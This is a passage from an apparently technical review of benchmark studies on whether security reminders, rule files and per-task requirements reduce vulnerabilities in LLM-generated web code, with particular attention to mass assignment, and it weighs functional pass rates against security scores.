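Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found a much smaller effect. They gave five models 50 prompts for security-sensitive code, first on their own and then with instructions to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow, and produce production-ready code. Integer overflow happens when a calculation's result is too large to store and wraps round to a small number. A program may then reserve too little memory and write past the end of it.

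The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent, which is ten programs out of 250. The results varied by model:

| Model | Plain prompt | Security instructions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% | −12 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% | −8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% | +2 |

Blain and Noiseux conclude that the four-point improvement "is noise" and that developers should not rely on such instructions. That conclusion is fair for their tasks, but the tasks are quite different from web backend code. The five categories are memory allocation, integer arithmetic, password handling, cryptography, and injection through user input, and none of them covers mass assignment. About a third of the programs are in C, where the programmer manages memory directly.

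Their method also differs from BaxBench's. Their tool looks for suspicious patterns and then, where it can, uses a solver to check whether some input would trigger the fault. The tool flagged 162 programs under the plain prompt. The solver found such an input for 90 of them, and the tool flagged the other 72 from patterns alone. The study has no functional tests, so it can't show whether the instructions broke anything.

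Blain and Noiseux asked for production-ready code in their instructions, but the instructions had little effect. That request worked best in the experiment accompanying the 200-application audit, where an agent was working in an existing project and could go back over its code. In Blain and Noiseux's trial, each model answered only once.

*RealSec-bench* (2026) tests code that has to fit into real repositories. All five models scored below 6 per cent for code that was both correct and secure. Security guidance in the prompt helped some models but hurt others, because their code no longer passed the functional tests. Generated functions have to work with existing code, so an extra check or a changed return value can break something elsewhere in the repository. This risk is lower in BaxBench, where models write programs from scratch.

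### When requirements arrive over several turns

Developers usually build an application over several prompts, asking for a profile page, then for roles, then for a page where administrators can manage users. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, built MT-Sec to measure how this affects the code. They took 792 tasks from BaxBench and SecCodePLT, another security benchmark with executable tests, and had GPT-4o rewrite each task as three types of conversation, with three requests per conversation. In an expansion, the requests add functions one by one. In an edit, the user changes earlier requirements, and in a refactoring, the user asks for a tidier structure. The final program must pass the same tests as the single-prompt version.

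CWE-915 is among the 27 weaknesses. BaxBench does not cover it, so the CWE-915 tasks must come from SecCodePLT, which supplied 22 to 24 tasks for each of its weaknesses. They make up about 3 per cent of all tasks, so results on them could vary widely with little effect on the combined scores.

Expansion lowered scores the most. Claude Opus 4's correct-and-secure rate fell from 51.9 per cent with a single prompt to 30.8 per cent. This was mostly because fewer programs worked, with the functional pass rate falling from 64.6 to 45.5 per cent. But the share of working programs that were secure also fell, from about 80 to 68 per cent. GPT-5's correct-and-secure rate fell even more when it worked through Aider, a coding agent, from 53.0 to 25.7 per cent.

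The lower scores seem to come from having to revise earlier code to meet a new requirement. The length of the conversation does not explain them. When Rawal and colleagues put two unrelated requests before the real one, o4-mini scored 58 per cent on the SecCodePLT tasks, about the same as its 56.8 per cent with a single prompt. With three related requests, it scored 38.7 per cent. In a small trial with 50 tasks, scores for all three models fell further as the researchers spread the requirements over up to ten turns.

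Many coding tools ask a model for only the lines that change, not the whole program. On the editing tasks from SecCodePLT, the share of GPT-4o's programs that were both correct and secure fell from 40.1 to 29.1 per cent when it wrote changes in this form, while the share that worked but were insecure rose from 16.0 to 19.8 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether a security reminder helps and where to put it. Each task has a "security policy" that describes the likely vulnerability, its risks and how to avoid it. Because the policy matches the weakness under test, it works much like a reminder written by someone who already knows the flaw. The table shows correct-and-secure rates for the expansion tasks.

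| Position of the policy | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no policy | 49.4% | 48.4% | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Single prompt with policy | 54.5% | 53.1% | 48.4% | 41.1% |
| Three turns, no policy | 30.6% | 31.0% | 26.7% | 26.0% |
| Three turns, in the system prompt | 32.4% | 33.0% | 28.9% | 24.1% |
| Three turns, in the first | 33.9% | 31.4% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
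| Three turns, in the last | 35.5% | 34.8% | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Three turns, in all of them | 32.3% | 33.1% | 30.0% | 28.5% |

With a single prompt, the policy raised scores by 1.3 to 5.7 points. Over three turns, it recovered only a small part of the drop from single-prompt scores. Even with the policy in its best position, every model scored well below its own single-prompt result without the policy.

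The three OpenAI models did best with the policy in the last turn. Repeating it in every turn was less effective for them. In some conversations, a model implemented the protection correctly, then reinterpreted the repeated policy and introduced a new error. DeepSeek-V3, however, gained most from a policy in the first turn.

Another reason to expect timing to matter for mass assignment is that the sensitive field may not exist yet when the reminder is given. If the first request creates a user with only a name and the second adds a role, then there is no field to exclude when the first turn says to "accept only fields the user may edit". Once `role` is added, the model has to apply that earlier reminder to a handler it has already written. MT-Sec does not test this case separately.

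The study's largest gains came from running tests. Aider received the benchmark's own tests and could revise a program up to three times after a failure. With o3, the correct-and-secure rate on the SecCodePLT expansion tasks rose from 37.8 to 92.7 per cent. Like an oracle reminder, this method relies on knowledge a developer rarely has, but it also gives the model evidence that its attempt failed.

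### Why a specific reminder might work better

One explanation is that a specific reminder specifies which property the code must have, whereas "follow best practices" leaves the model to work that out. The benchmark results fit this explanation only loosely. On BaxBench, the generic reminder had almost no effect on the weaker models but coincided with a ten-point gain for Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that a strong model can work out much of what is required.

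A more direct test would keep the form of the advice and change only its relevance. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) contains one. Its method, BRACE, analyses the risks of a task and adds matching entries from the CWE catalogue to the prompt. The control adds random entries instead. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the share of safe code was as follows:

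| Language | Matching entries | Random entries | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 94.4% | 14.1% | 80.3 |
| Java | 95.8% | 66.9% | 28.9 |

Both prompts contained detailed security text, so merely mentioning security can't explain the gap. The relevance of the text matters, at least for this model. This measure covers only safety, whereas BaxBench also tests whether programs work. On BaxBench, BRACE gave the best balance of security and function in the three languages tested, but it modestly reduced functional correctness.

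In Blain and Noiseux's trial, by contrast, the instructions named integer overflow, yet the rate of memory-allocation flaws, which often come from overflow, hardly changed. When the researchers asked the models for a security review of 89 of their own programs with proven flaws, however, the models identified the problem in 70. A reminder may therefore help mainly by directing the model's attention to something it already knows, though it sometimes fails to do so.

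To prevent mass assignment, the model needs the application's own rule about which fields a user may change, as well as a reminder of the risk. The following reminders for the profile handler with `name` and `role` give different amounts of that rule. They are invented examples, not benchmark prompts.

| Kind of reminder | Text | What the model still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "Follow security best practices." | Which weaknesses apply, and which fields are privileged |
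| Names the weakness | "Prevent mass assignment." | Which fields are privileged |
| States the rule | "On their own profile, users may change only `name`. Ignore any other field in the request." | How to implement the rule |

Once a reminder names the weakness, a capable model will probably treat `role` as privileged, but it may not do the same for `email` or `team_id`. Only the last reminder settles which fields are privileged, because it states the complete requirement, and it needs no security vocabulary to do so.

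None of these benchmarks compares the three on an exploit that submits a privileged field. A fair trial would need both that exploit and a functional test to check that an administrator can still change a role.

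## Trials of security requirements selected for each task

A reminder that states the exact rule leaves the model with the least to infer, but someone has to write one for each task. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Pedro Farinha tested a server that automates part of this work. It reads the task, looks up security requirements that seem to apply, and supplies them before the model writes any code. The resulting programs were more secure, but more of them failed their functional tests.

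The trials cover vulnerabilities in general and have no separate result for mass assignment. But in one case, a requirement to reject undeclared fields broke a valid login.

### How the server selects requirements

The requirements come from a security manual that Farinha wrote and turned into a database. Coding agents query the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The agent sends the text of the task, the kind of work (here, writing code) and a risk level, which Farinha fixed at the middle of three levels. The server matches terms in the task to groups of requirements and returns the requirements in those groups that apply at that risk level, without example code.

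One task asks for a function that calculates the n-th Fibonacci number and handles invalid input. The server returned 15 basic requirements, such as "general validation of external input", each with only an identifier and a name. The model then wrote a program that rejects any n above 100,000, a limit the model chose itself. Without the requirements, the model set no limit, and for n = 10¹⁵ the program ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds.

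The server's answers are at least 45,000 characters long. In 41 of the 59 sessions in the first trial, the agent saved the answer to a file and read only part of it. Farinha did not check whether the selected requirements were the right ones, and no outside expert has reviewed the manual's content.

Farinha is therefore evaluating their own product. The effect on the results is limited because other researchers wrote the benchmarks and Farinha released this version of the server before first using them.

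### The DualGauge trial

*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 307 short programming tasks, each with about six functional tests and six security tests. Each prompt describes a function or small program in words, without code. Functional tests compare the program's output with the expected output. Each security test tries one attack, and the program passes if it stops the attack, whatever defence it uses. A language model judges whether the attack succeeded, using the code, the output and a record of which lines ran.

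Farinha drew 59 Python tasks at random. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, did each task once without the requirements and once with them.

| Measure | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all security tests | 26 of 59 (44.1%) | 46 of 59 (78.0%) |
| Passes all functional tests | 25 of 59 (42.4%) | 20 of 59 (33.9%) |
| Passes both | 12 of 59 (20.3%) | 18 of 59 (30.5%) |
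| Individual security tests passed | 287 of 371 (77.4%) | 345 of 371 (93.0%) |
| Individual functional tests passed | 272 of 390 (69.7%) | 267 of 390 (68.5%) |

With the requirements, 23 tasks newly passed all their security tests and three no longer did. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gains were in path traversal, from 16 to 30 of 34 tests, and in log injection (forging entries in a log file), from none to all nine.

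Farinha's main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of tasks that pass both sets of tests. Eight tasks improved on this measure and two got worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 per cent of the time, so this result is inconclusive.

A program can pass every security test without working. Of the 20 additional programs that did so with the requirements, 14 failed at least one functional test. (The number that were secure but not fully functional rose from 14 to 28.)

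The security score depends little on whether a program works, as a fault in the test software showed. The fault initially stopped 22 of the 59 programs written with the requirements from starting, yet 44 of the 59 passed all their security tests, so at least seven programs that never started must have counted as secure. After Farinha repaired the fault, the number of secure programs rose only to 46, while the number that passed both sets of tests rose from 11 to 18. The repair was justified because the fault was not in the programs. Without it, though, the requirements would have shown no gain over the baseline, in which 12 programs passed both sets.

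The judge models also make mistakes. Patir and colleagues checked GPT-5 nano against 307 human verdicts and found 36 errors, including 16 tests that it wrongly passed. Farinha used GPT-4o and did not check whether it was too lenient. It passed both programs in the Fibonacci task, including the one that ran for 60 seconds.

The absolute scores depend heavily on such choices. With the same agent and model, Patir and colleagues measured 21.7 per cent for full functionality and 19.4 per cent for full security in Python, about half of Farinha's baseline figures. The comparison between Farinha's two conditions is more informative, but it may favour the requirements because Farinha spent a day adjusting the agent's instructions in exploratory runs that included 33 of the 59 tasks.

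### How secure among correct can mislead

Farinha also ran the 28 BaxBench scenarios, which test the running program with exploits and don't use a judge. In the direct-call run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each FastAPI program in a single call. It could not query the server itself, so a separate agent queried it, removed the requirements it considered irrelevant, and added the rest, typically 18 of 39, to the prompt.

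In two further runs, Claude Code queried the server and wrote the programs, using FastAPI in one and Flask, another Python framework, in the other. The table also includes BaxBench's oracle reminder, which lists the weaknesses being tested.

| Run | Prompt | Functional (of 28) | Correct and secure (of 28) | Secure among correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call, FastAPI | Plain | 26 | 17 | 65% |
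| Direct call, FastAPI | Selected requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Direct call, FastAPI | Oracle reminder | 27 | 23 | 85% |
| Agent, FastAPI | Plain | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Agent, FastAPI | Selected requirements | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Agent, FastAPI | Oracle reminder | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| Agent, Flask | Plain | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Agent, Flask | Selected requirements | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| Agent, Flask | Oracle reminder | 18 | 15 | 83% |

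Farinha emphasizes the last column, where the selected requirements come close to the oracle reminder in the direct-call run without any knowledge of the tests. But a developer needs a program that both works and is secure. That rate is the functional pass rate multiplied by secure among correct:

- Plain prompt: 26/28 × 17/26 = 17/28, or 61 per cent.
- Selected requirements: 21/28 × 18/21 = 18/28, or 64 per cent.

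Secure among correct rose by 20 points, but the correct-and-secure rate rose by less than four, which is one program.

The secure-among-correct rate counts only working programs, so an intervention can raise it by breaking insecure ones. With the plain prompt, nine of the 26 working programs were open to attack, so 65 per cent were secure. If an intervention broke five of those nine and changed nothing else, the rate would rise to 81 per cent (17 of 21), but the developer would still have 17 secure, working programs.

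With the selected security requirements, six tasks gained a correct and secure program and five lost one. Only one task went from failing its functional tests to passing them, so at least five of the six gains replaced a working but vulnerable program with a secure one. The requirements therefore fixed real flaws, but the net gain was only one program.

In both agent runs, the share of correct programs that were also secure rose, but the number of programs that were both correct and secure fell, from 16 to 15 with FastAPI and from 18 to 16 with Flask. None of these changes is statistically significant. With 28 tasks and one program per task, the direct-call comparison had about a 14 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 12.5 points, so it cannot rule out a useful benefit.

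Farinha also measures how often an exploit succeeded among programs where every security test finished, which doesn't depend on the functional tests. In the direct-call run, this fell from nine of 23 programs without the requirements to three of 18 with them. But the measure has a similar weakness, because stricter programs often refused the input an exploit needed. Ten programs with the requirements had no complete security result, compared with five without them.

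*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), which also used BaxBench, gives a much more extreme example. One method it tested, FDSP, has a model repair its code repeatedly until a static analysis tool raises no more warnings. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of programs that the exploits broke into fell from 32.1 per cent to zero. But the functional pass rate also fell, from 65.9 to 2.4 per cent, because the repairs changed the network address the server listened on, and neither the tests nor the exploits could reach the server. The programs that still worked were all secure, so secure among correct rose from 59 to 100 per cent.

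### The login that failed

One of the programs that stopped working in Farinha's direct-call run was a service for registering users and logging them in. Its specification declares two fields for a login request, `email` and `password`. The requirements in the prompt included advice to use strict Pydantic models and reject unknown fields. The model followed it with a schema like this:

```python
class LoginRequest(BaseModel):
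    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")
    email: EmailStr
    password: str
```

The functional test registers a user and then sends the same object again to log in:

```json
{"email": "user1@example.com", "password": "pass1", "name": "John Doe"}
```

The login schema does not declare `name`, so Pydantic raised an error. The program answered every such error with status 401 (authentication failed), although the test had sent the right email address and password and expected to succeed. One of the three security tests logged in the same way and ended without a result, so the program's security also remained unknown. The program from the plain prompt, which did not forbid extra fields, passed the functional tests and resisted every exploit.

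Changing one setting would have avoided the error:

```python
model_config = ConfigDict(extra="ignore")
```

Pydantic would then drop `name`, the login in the test would succeed, and the schema would still be an allowlist. Rejecting extra fields added no protection against mass assignment here, because a login handler only has to check the password and has no reason to copy the request into the user's record.

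Rejecting unknown fields has the advantage of making errors and attacks visible. If a client misspells an optional field, a server that drops unknown fields ignores the change but reports success, while a server that rejects them returns an error that identifies the problem. Rejected requests that contain `role` or `is_admin` can also alert the operator that somebody is probing for privileged fields.

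The login program lost much of this advantage because it responded to an extra field the same way it responded to a wrong password. An error that named the undeclared field would have been more useful. Alternatively, the program could log the names of undeclared fields and then drop the fields. The operator could then see probing without breaking clients, but a client would get no error for a misspelled field name.

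Rejecting unknown fields causes the fewest problems in a new application where one team controls the server and every client, because the team will notice an extra field in its first tests. It causes more problems when clients outside the team's control already depend on the server. A requirement to "reject unknown fields" on every endpoint does not account for this difference.

### Tests that penalize strict code

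In the direct-call run, six tasks passed their functional tests with the plain prompt but failed when the security requirements were added. Two failures were ordinary mistakes: a validator rejected every valid expression, and a program used a library that was not installed. In the other four, including the login task, the program was stricter than the test allowed. One would not start with an 11-character secret, one rejected the password `pass1` as too short, and one rejected a request that did not state its content type.

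Farinha argues that the tests are at fault in such failures, because they use values the task never mentions. The argument is convincing for passwords, since guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, set a minimum of eight characters. It is less convincing for the login, where the extra field was harmless and the task did not ask for an error.

To see how much the test values mattered, Farinha reran the agents' programs with longer passwords and secrets and with valid card numbers. The table shows how many of the 28 programs were correct and secure. The figures with the original values differ slightly from those above because Farinha used an updated version of BaxBench.

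| Framework | Prompt | Original values | Revised values |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | Plain | 17 | 17 |
| FastAPI | Selected requirements | 16 | 20 |
| Flask | Plain | 19 | 19 |
| Flask | Selected requirements | 17 | 19 |

The revised values removed the disadvantage of the requirements, which supports the argument that the tests caused much of the loss. They don't establish that the requirements help, because Farinha chose the values after seeing the results and neither remaining comparison is statistically significant.

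On DualGauge, Farinha examined the 17 tasks that newly passed all their security tests but failed a functional one. The causes were as follows:

| Cause | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The program enforced a security requirement that the test did not expect | 7 |
| The test checked a detail that the task did not specify | 4 |
| The test software or its environment did not run the program as intended | 4 |
| The program contained a mistake | 2 |

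A cited standard supports the program in only one of the seven conflicts over security. The others concern defensible practices that no standard requires. Farinha assigned the cause of each failure alone, after seeing the results, and marks four causes as only probable. Someone with no stake in the server might have blamed the programs for more of the failures.

The tests may also miss some of the benefit, because BaxBench runs only one to four security tests per scenario. When Farinha searched the code from the direct-call run, 16 of the 28 programs generated with the requirements limited the rate or size of requests, and 25 limited the length of fields. None of the programs from the plain prompt did either. The search doesn't show whether these protections work, and each one could also make a program reject legitimate requests.

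Telling models to put the task first may not prevent this. Lunghi and colleagues told models to follow a security recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. One recommendation conflicted with the network address the task required, and the models still removed that address in 79 of 83 cases.

### Specification failures and capability failures

Farinha distinguishes two reasons why a model may leave out a protection. In a capability failure, the model cannot implement it. In a specification failure, the model has not been told that the protection is required and does not infer it. Stating the requirement in the prompt should fix only a specification failure.

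Some failures remain even when the prompt contains requirements, because none of them covers the weakness. In one BaxBench scenario, an exploit sends a text pattern that takes an extremely long time to evaluate. The server returned 41 requirements, none of which covered this attack, and the exploit succeeded both with and without them. It failed against the program written with the oracle reminder, which named the weakness.

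The strongest evidence for specification failures comes from the BRACE experiments in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. Across four models and three languages, an average of 88.0 per cent of programs were safe when the prompt gave only the names and catalogue numbers of the relevant weaknesses. Full descriptions raised this to 91.2 per cent, but with descriptions of random weaknesses it was only 44.2 per cent. The models could evidently avoid most of these weaknesses without advice on how to do so, once the prompt identified the relevant ones.

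BRACE also did better than Farinha's server at keeping programs functional. The table shows its BaxBench results with the model Gemma4-31B:

| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.9% | 33.8% |
| Generic reminder | 64.6% | 37.3% |
| Weaknesses selected for the task | 62.0% | 42.2% |

Selecting security requirements for each task added almost five points to the gain from a generic reminder. Most of the improvement was in Go. In JavaScript, prompts with the selected weaknesses did only one point better than the plain prompt.

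Farinha's trials don't include a comparison with a generic reminder, which is a serious gap. In BaxBench's results for Opus 4.5, the model used in the direct-call run, the correct-and-secure rate was 56.1 per cent with the plain prompt, 66.1 per cent with a generic reminder and 68.6 per cent with the oracle reminder. One general sentence thus achieved about four-fifths of the gain from naming the exact weaknesses. These rates are averages over all 14 frameworks, so they can't be compared directly with Farinha's FastAPI run, but they leave open whether a server that selects requirements would do any better than a generic reminder.

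Patir and colleagues explain insecure code differently. They examined 60 failures in detail. In nine of the ten that involved input checks, the program contained a check that looked reasonable but did not stop the attack. They conclude that models have learned about security requirements but apply them incompletely. These failures don't fit neatly into either of Farinha's categories, since the model identified the need for a check and could write one. A requirement may still help here if it specifies what the check must cover.

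The schemas in Khan's thesis that let new users choose their own role are also incomplete protections. They lacked a rule specific to the application, which a general catalogue of requirements cannot contain. A catalogue could still require the model to list the fields that only the server may set and leave them out of every schema for ordinary users. The model would have to identify those fields itself, and Farinha's trials do not measure how well it would do so.

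## Static-analysis comparisons of security rule sets

Scanning generated code takes less effort than running and attacking it, so researchers can test a set of security rules on hundreds or thousands of prompts. In one such comparison, Cisco gave a coding agent access to 22 security rules, and scanners reported 36 per cent fewer findings. In another, Sandeep Dhuri, an independent researcher, put a 267-word specification before each task, and the number of defects fell by 84 per cent.

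Neither comparison measured mass assignment, and neither tested whether the programs worked.

### Cisco's 22 rules

Cisco developed Project CodeGuard, an open-source collection of security rules for coding agents. Bartlett's *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?* describes how the Cisco team tested its own rules.

The team compared a baseline GPT-5 agent that had no tools with a CodeGuard agent, also running GPT-5, that could call tools for guidance on subjects such as password handling or database queries. The CodeGuard agent's system prompt told it to check for "relevant coding guidelines" before writing code. The team left the word "security" out of that prompt so that the prompt itself would not remind the agent about security.

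The agent therefore fetched rules on demand, whereas a rule file is in the model's context from the start. This difference could matter for mass assignment, because an agent asked to let users edit their profile may not look up security guidance. Bartlett recommends copying the same rules into a repository, but the experiment did not test that.

Each agent answered 2,717 prompts in nine programming languages. Semgrep scanned all the code, CodeQL scanned the datasets it was suited to, and the team counted only findings rated as errors or warnings. The prompts came from three benchmarks:

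| Benchmark | Prompts | Findings without rules | Findings with rules | Reduction | p-value | Code with no findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP-style | 680 | 107 | 65 | 39.3% | 0.006 | 88.8% → 92.2% |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 66 | 27 | 59.1% | 0.002 | 68.6% → 85.1% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 28.9% | 0.012 | 91.2% → 93.1% |
| Total | 2,717 | 415 | 264 | 36.4% | | |

Cisco wrote the OWASP-style prompts to match its rules, but that can't explain the whole effect, because the largest reduction was on SecurityEval, which comes from the University of Notre Dame. The smallest reduction was on Meta's CyberSecEval, which has by far the most prompts.

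Most of the code had no findings even without the rules. Going by the percentages in the last column, the scanners flagged about 283 (10.4 per cent) of the 2,717 answers from the baseline agent and about 203 (7.5 per cent) of those from the CodeGuard agent. The rules therefore reduced the number of flagged answers by about three per hundred.

Nobody checked the findings by hand, and raw scanner output can contain many false alarms. In *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026* (Cankurt, 2026), for example, only 175 of 1,173 findings in generated code were real. Code from both of Cisco's agents went through the same scanners, which makes the comparison fairer, but a rule could still reduce the number of findings without making the code safer.

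Bartlett does not report any functional tests, and the article's example shows why they matter. The task was to decode data from a request and deserialize it (turn it back into an object). The baseline agent used Python's `pickle` format, which can run an attacker's code when it loads the data. The CodeGuard agent used JSON, which is safer, but if existing clients send pickled data, the new version will fail on every request.

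The baseline code passes an `encoding` argument to Flask's `get_data` method, which doesn't accept one, so the program would crash before it reached the dangerous line. A functional test would have failed this program, but the scanner counted it as a vulnerability that the rules removed.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the rules' content from the effect of the extra step of looking them up. A third agent with irrelevant guidelines would have shown how much of the improvement came from the lookup alone.

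### Dhuri's specification preamble

*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) argues that most instruction files describe how a team works, when they should state what must be true of the code. The preamble in the study states such requirements for finance and healthcare software. It forbids floating-point numbers for money, because they cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly, and requires slow, salted hashes for passwords. It also requires any handler that a client might call twice to check an idempotency key, an identifier that prevents duplicate payments.

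Five models each wrote Python code for 50 backend tasks, once from the task alone and once with the preamble in front of it. Dhuri fixed the hypotheses, scoring and analysis before generating any responses, and kept the first response to every prompt, retrying only after an error or an empty reply. These precautions matter because Dhuri wrote the preamble, the checkers that scored the code, and a book promoting the idea.

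Each of the nine checkers analyses code structure for one kind of defect. Dhuri assigned each task the checkers that suited it, and each checker could count at most one defect per program.

| Model | Defects without preamble | Defects with preamble | Reduction per task | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 | 0.70 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 | 0.68 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 30 | 2 | 0.56 | 93% |
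| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 | 0.40 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 | 0.16 | 67% |
| Total | 148 | 23 | 0.50 | 84% |

The 50 tasks have 106 assigned checks in total, which makes 530 across the five models in each condition. The models failed 28 per cent of these checks without the preamble and 4 per cent with it. The improvement was statistically significant for every model.

The models that started with the most defects improved the most per task. Dhuri concludes that the preamble supplies discipline a model lacks. The starting counts also limited how much each model could improve. GPT-5.6 Sol started with only 12 defects in 50 tasks, so its reduction could not have exceeded 0.24 per task.

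Most of the defects that disappeared were not security flaws in the usual sense:

| Group of tasks | Defects without preamble | Defects with preamble | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 66 | 8 | 88% |
| Repeated requests | 32 | 2 | 94% |
| Dates and times | 31 | 5 | 84% |
| Authentication and access | 19 | 8 | 58% |

Authentication and access, the group closest to mass assignment, improved the least. Gemini's defects in this group fell from five to four, and DeepSeek had one in both conditions. Dhuri suggests that models already avoid the best-known security flaws, such as SQL injection, but that a general instruction may not fully prevent others, such as redirects to an attacker's site.

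Dhuri also ran Bandit, which was developed independently of the preamble. Its medium- and high-severity findings fell from 53 to 11, and they fell for every model. This is good evidence that the preamble changed the code in ways that Dhuri's own checkers did not define.

The study did not measure functional correctness. The only related evidence is a later check of whether the programs compile, which shows that Python can parse them but not that they do the task. Only one complete program failed to compile, and it was written without the preamble.

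Another 16 programs were incomplete because their text was cut off in transmission, and 14 of these were from the preamble condition. Some checkers could not read them, so they reported no defects, which favoured the preamble. But when Dhuri left out every affected pair, the effect did not shrink. For Claude, which had most of the incomplete programs, the reduction grew from 0.68 to 0.84 defects per task.

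The preamble could still make a program fail its task. For example, a payment handler that requires an idempotency key will reject requests from a client that doesn't send one. The strict login schema in Farinha's trials created the same kind of conflict. Dhuri concludes that the preamble "does not hurt", but the results support this only for the defects Dhuri counted.

Dhuri also acknowledges that no condition used a neutral preamble of the same length, so some of the benefit may come from the model reasoning for longer before it writes code. But Dhuri notes that two scheduling tasks emphasized time zones in their own text, and no model produced a date defect on either, with or without the preamble. This suggests that the benefit comes from stating the requirement.

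If so, the equivalent for mass assignment would be a statement of who may set each privileged field. Dhuri's preamble is the same for every task and, as Dhuri notes, cannot include task-specific requirements. Dhuri sent it as part of the prompt and left its use as a standing AGENTS.md file to a later study.

### What a static rule can recognize

The following two lines, for a site built with Django, a Python web framework, show how far a scanner can get with mass assignment. Each creates a member's record from a registration request:

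```python
# Version 1
Member.objects.create(**request.data)

# Version 2
Member.objects.create(name=request.data["name"], role=request.data["role"])
```

The two asterisks in version 1 copy every field of the request into the new record. A scanner can flag this without any information about the site, because passing a whole request to a database record is risky whatever the fields are. The Semgrep security-audit set that Cisco used has a rule for this pattern. The rule's advice is to assign each field individually.

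Version 2 follows that advice, which removes the warning, but a new member can still register as an administrator. The same line would be correct on a page where administrators create accounts for other people. A scanner can't distinguish these cases from the line alone, just as Khan's scanners passed schemas that wrongly declared `role`.

A model that switches from version 1 to version 2 therefore lowers the count of mass assignment findings without fixing the flaw.

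A rule that searches for specific text can miss even code that copies a whole request. For example, a rule that searches for `**request.` misses code that stores `request.data` in a variable called `data` and then calls `create(**data)`. It also misses the FastAPI handler that copies Ana's whole request, because that handler calls `update(body)`. An even narrower rule, Semgrep's *mass-assignment-protection-disabled* for Ruby on Rails, matches only calls that include the option `:without_protection => true`.

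A tool that follows data through the program can handle renamed variables. CodeQL's Ruby rule traces user input to the operation that sets the fields, but it also would not flag an explicit list that includes `role`.

Developers can supply the missing knowledge themselves. Once they have decided that nobody may choose a role or a balance at registration, one line in the project's tests can enforce it for a Pydantic schema:

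```python
assert not {"role", "balance"} & set(UserCreate.model_fields)
```

The test fails if `UserCreate` defines or inherits either field. It would have caught all three schemas Khan found, but only because someone had already written down the policy.

### Whether either study could have detected mass assignment

Mass assignment could not have affected the results of Dhuri's study, because neither the study's nine checkers nor Bandit tests which fields a client may set. The nine checkers cover floating-point money, exact comparison of such amounts, dates without a time zone, SQL injection, unsafe redirects, path traversal, secrets in the code, weak password storage and missing idempotency checks.

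The preamble does include a related instruction to validate inputs where they enter the program and reject them if validation fails. A model might respond by writing an input schema. But no checker tests whether the code follows that instruction, and a schema that declares `role` as a string would satisfy it while still accepting that field from the client.

Cisco's scanners could have detected a few cases of mass assignment. Semgrep's security-audit set contains the Django rule, which is also in its Django set, and two rules for Ruby on Rails. CodeQL's rule is also for Ruby. The experiment's nine languages did not include Ruby, so only the Django rule could have matched, and only in Python code that used the exact pattern.

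The flaw also had few chances to appear because most prompts asked for a single file rather than a full service, and a snippet seldom includes both a user record with privileged fields and a handler that updates it. Bartlett gives no separate count for CWE-915.

Project CodeGuard's *Framework & Language Guides* covers mass assignment by name for Laravel, a PHP framework. It recommends replacing `$request->all()`, which returns every submitted field, with `$request->only()` or `$request->validated()`, which return chosen fields. For Django REST Framework, it recommends that serializers, which act as input schemas, list their fields explicitly instead of including all of them. The file has no section on FastAPI or Pydantic, and its sections on Ruby on Rails and Node.js don't cover request binding.

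A second file, Project CodeGuard's *Input Validation & Injection Defense*, recommends allowlists wherever untrusted data enters a program. Like the framework guide, it encourages the model to name the accepted fields. An agent that follows this advice should copy whole requests less often, though it could still list `role` among the accepted fields.

### What a fall in findings supports

Rules can reduce one kind of flaw much more than another, so a fall in the total cannot be applied to a flaw that nobody counted. The clearest illustration is Secure Code Warrior's *AI Trust Index* (2026), published by a company that sells guidance for coding agents. Models build an expense-tracking application in 11 frameworks, three scanners examine the code, and an AI agent removes false alarms. The company reran some of the models with secure-coding rules in context:

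| Weakness | Change with rules |
|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | Fell 50–79% |
| Sensitive data in log files | Fell 10–30% |
| Unchecked exceptions | Rose 3–25% |

These figures are favourable because the index shows only the best result for each model tested with several rule sets. Even so, one weakness became more common. The application has user accounts and payments, so mass assignment could occur in many places, but the company reports no result for it.

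The effect of instructions also depends on the model. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security firm IOActive, tested several kinds of guidance with 730 prompts and automatic detectors. OpenAI's Codex app scored 78.7 per cent for security on its own and 83.8 per cent with a "security skill", a package of specialized instructions. In a separate trial of nine models, adding "write secure code" to the prompt lowered seven scores and raised only those of the two Claude models. Examples of secure and insecure code worked better, raising six of the nine scores above their baseline.

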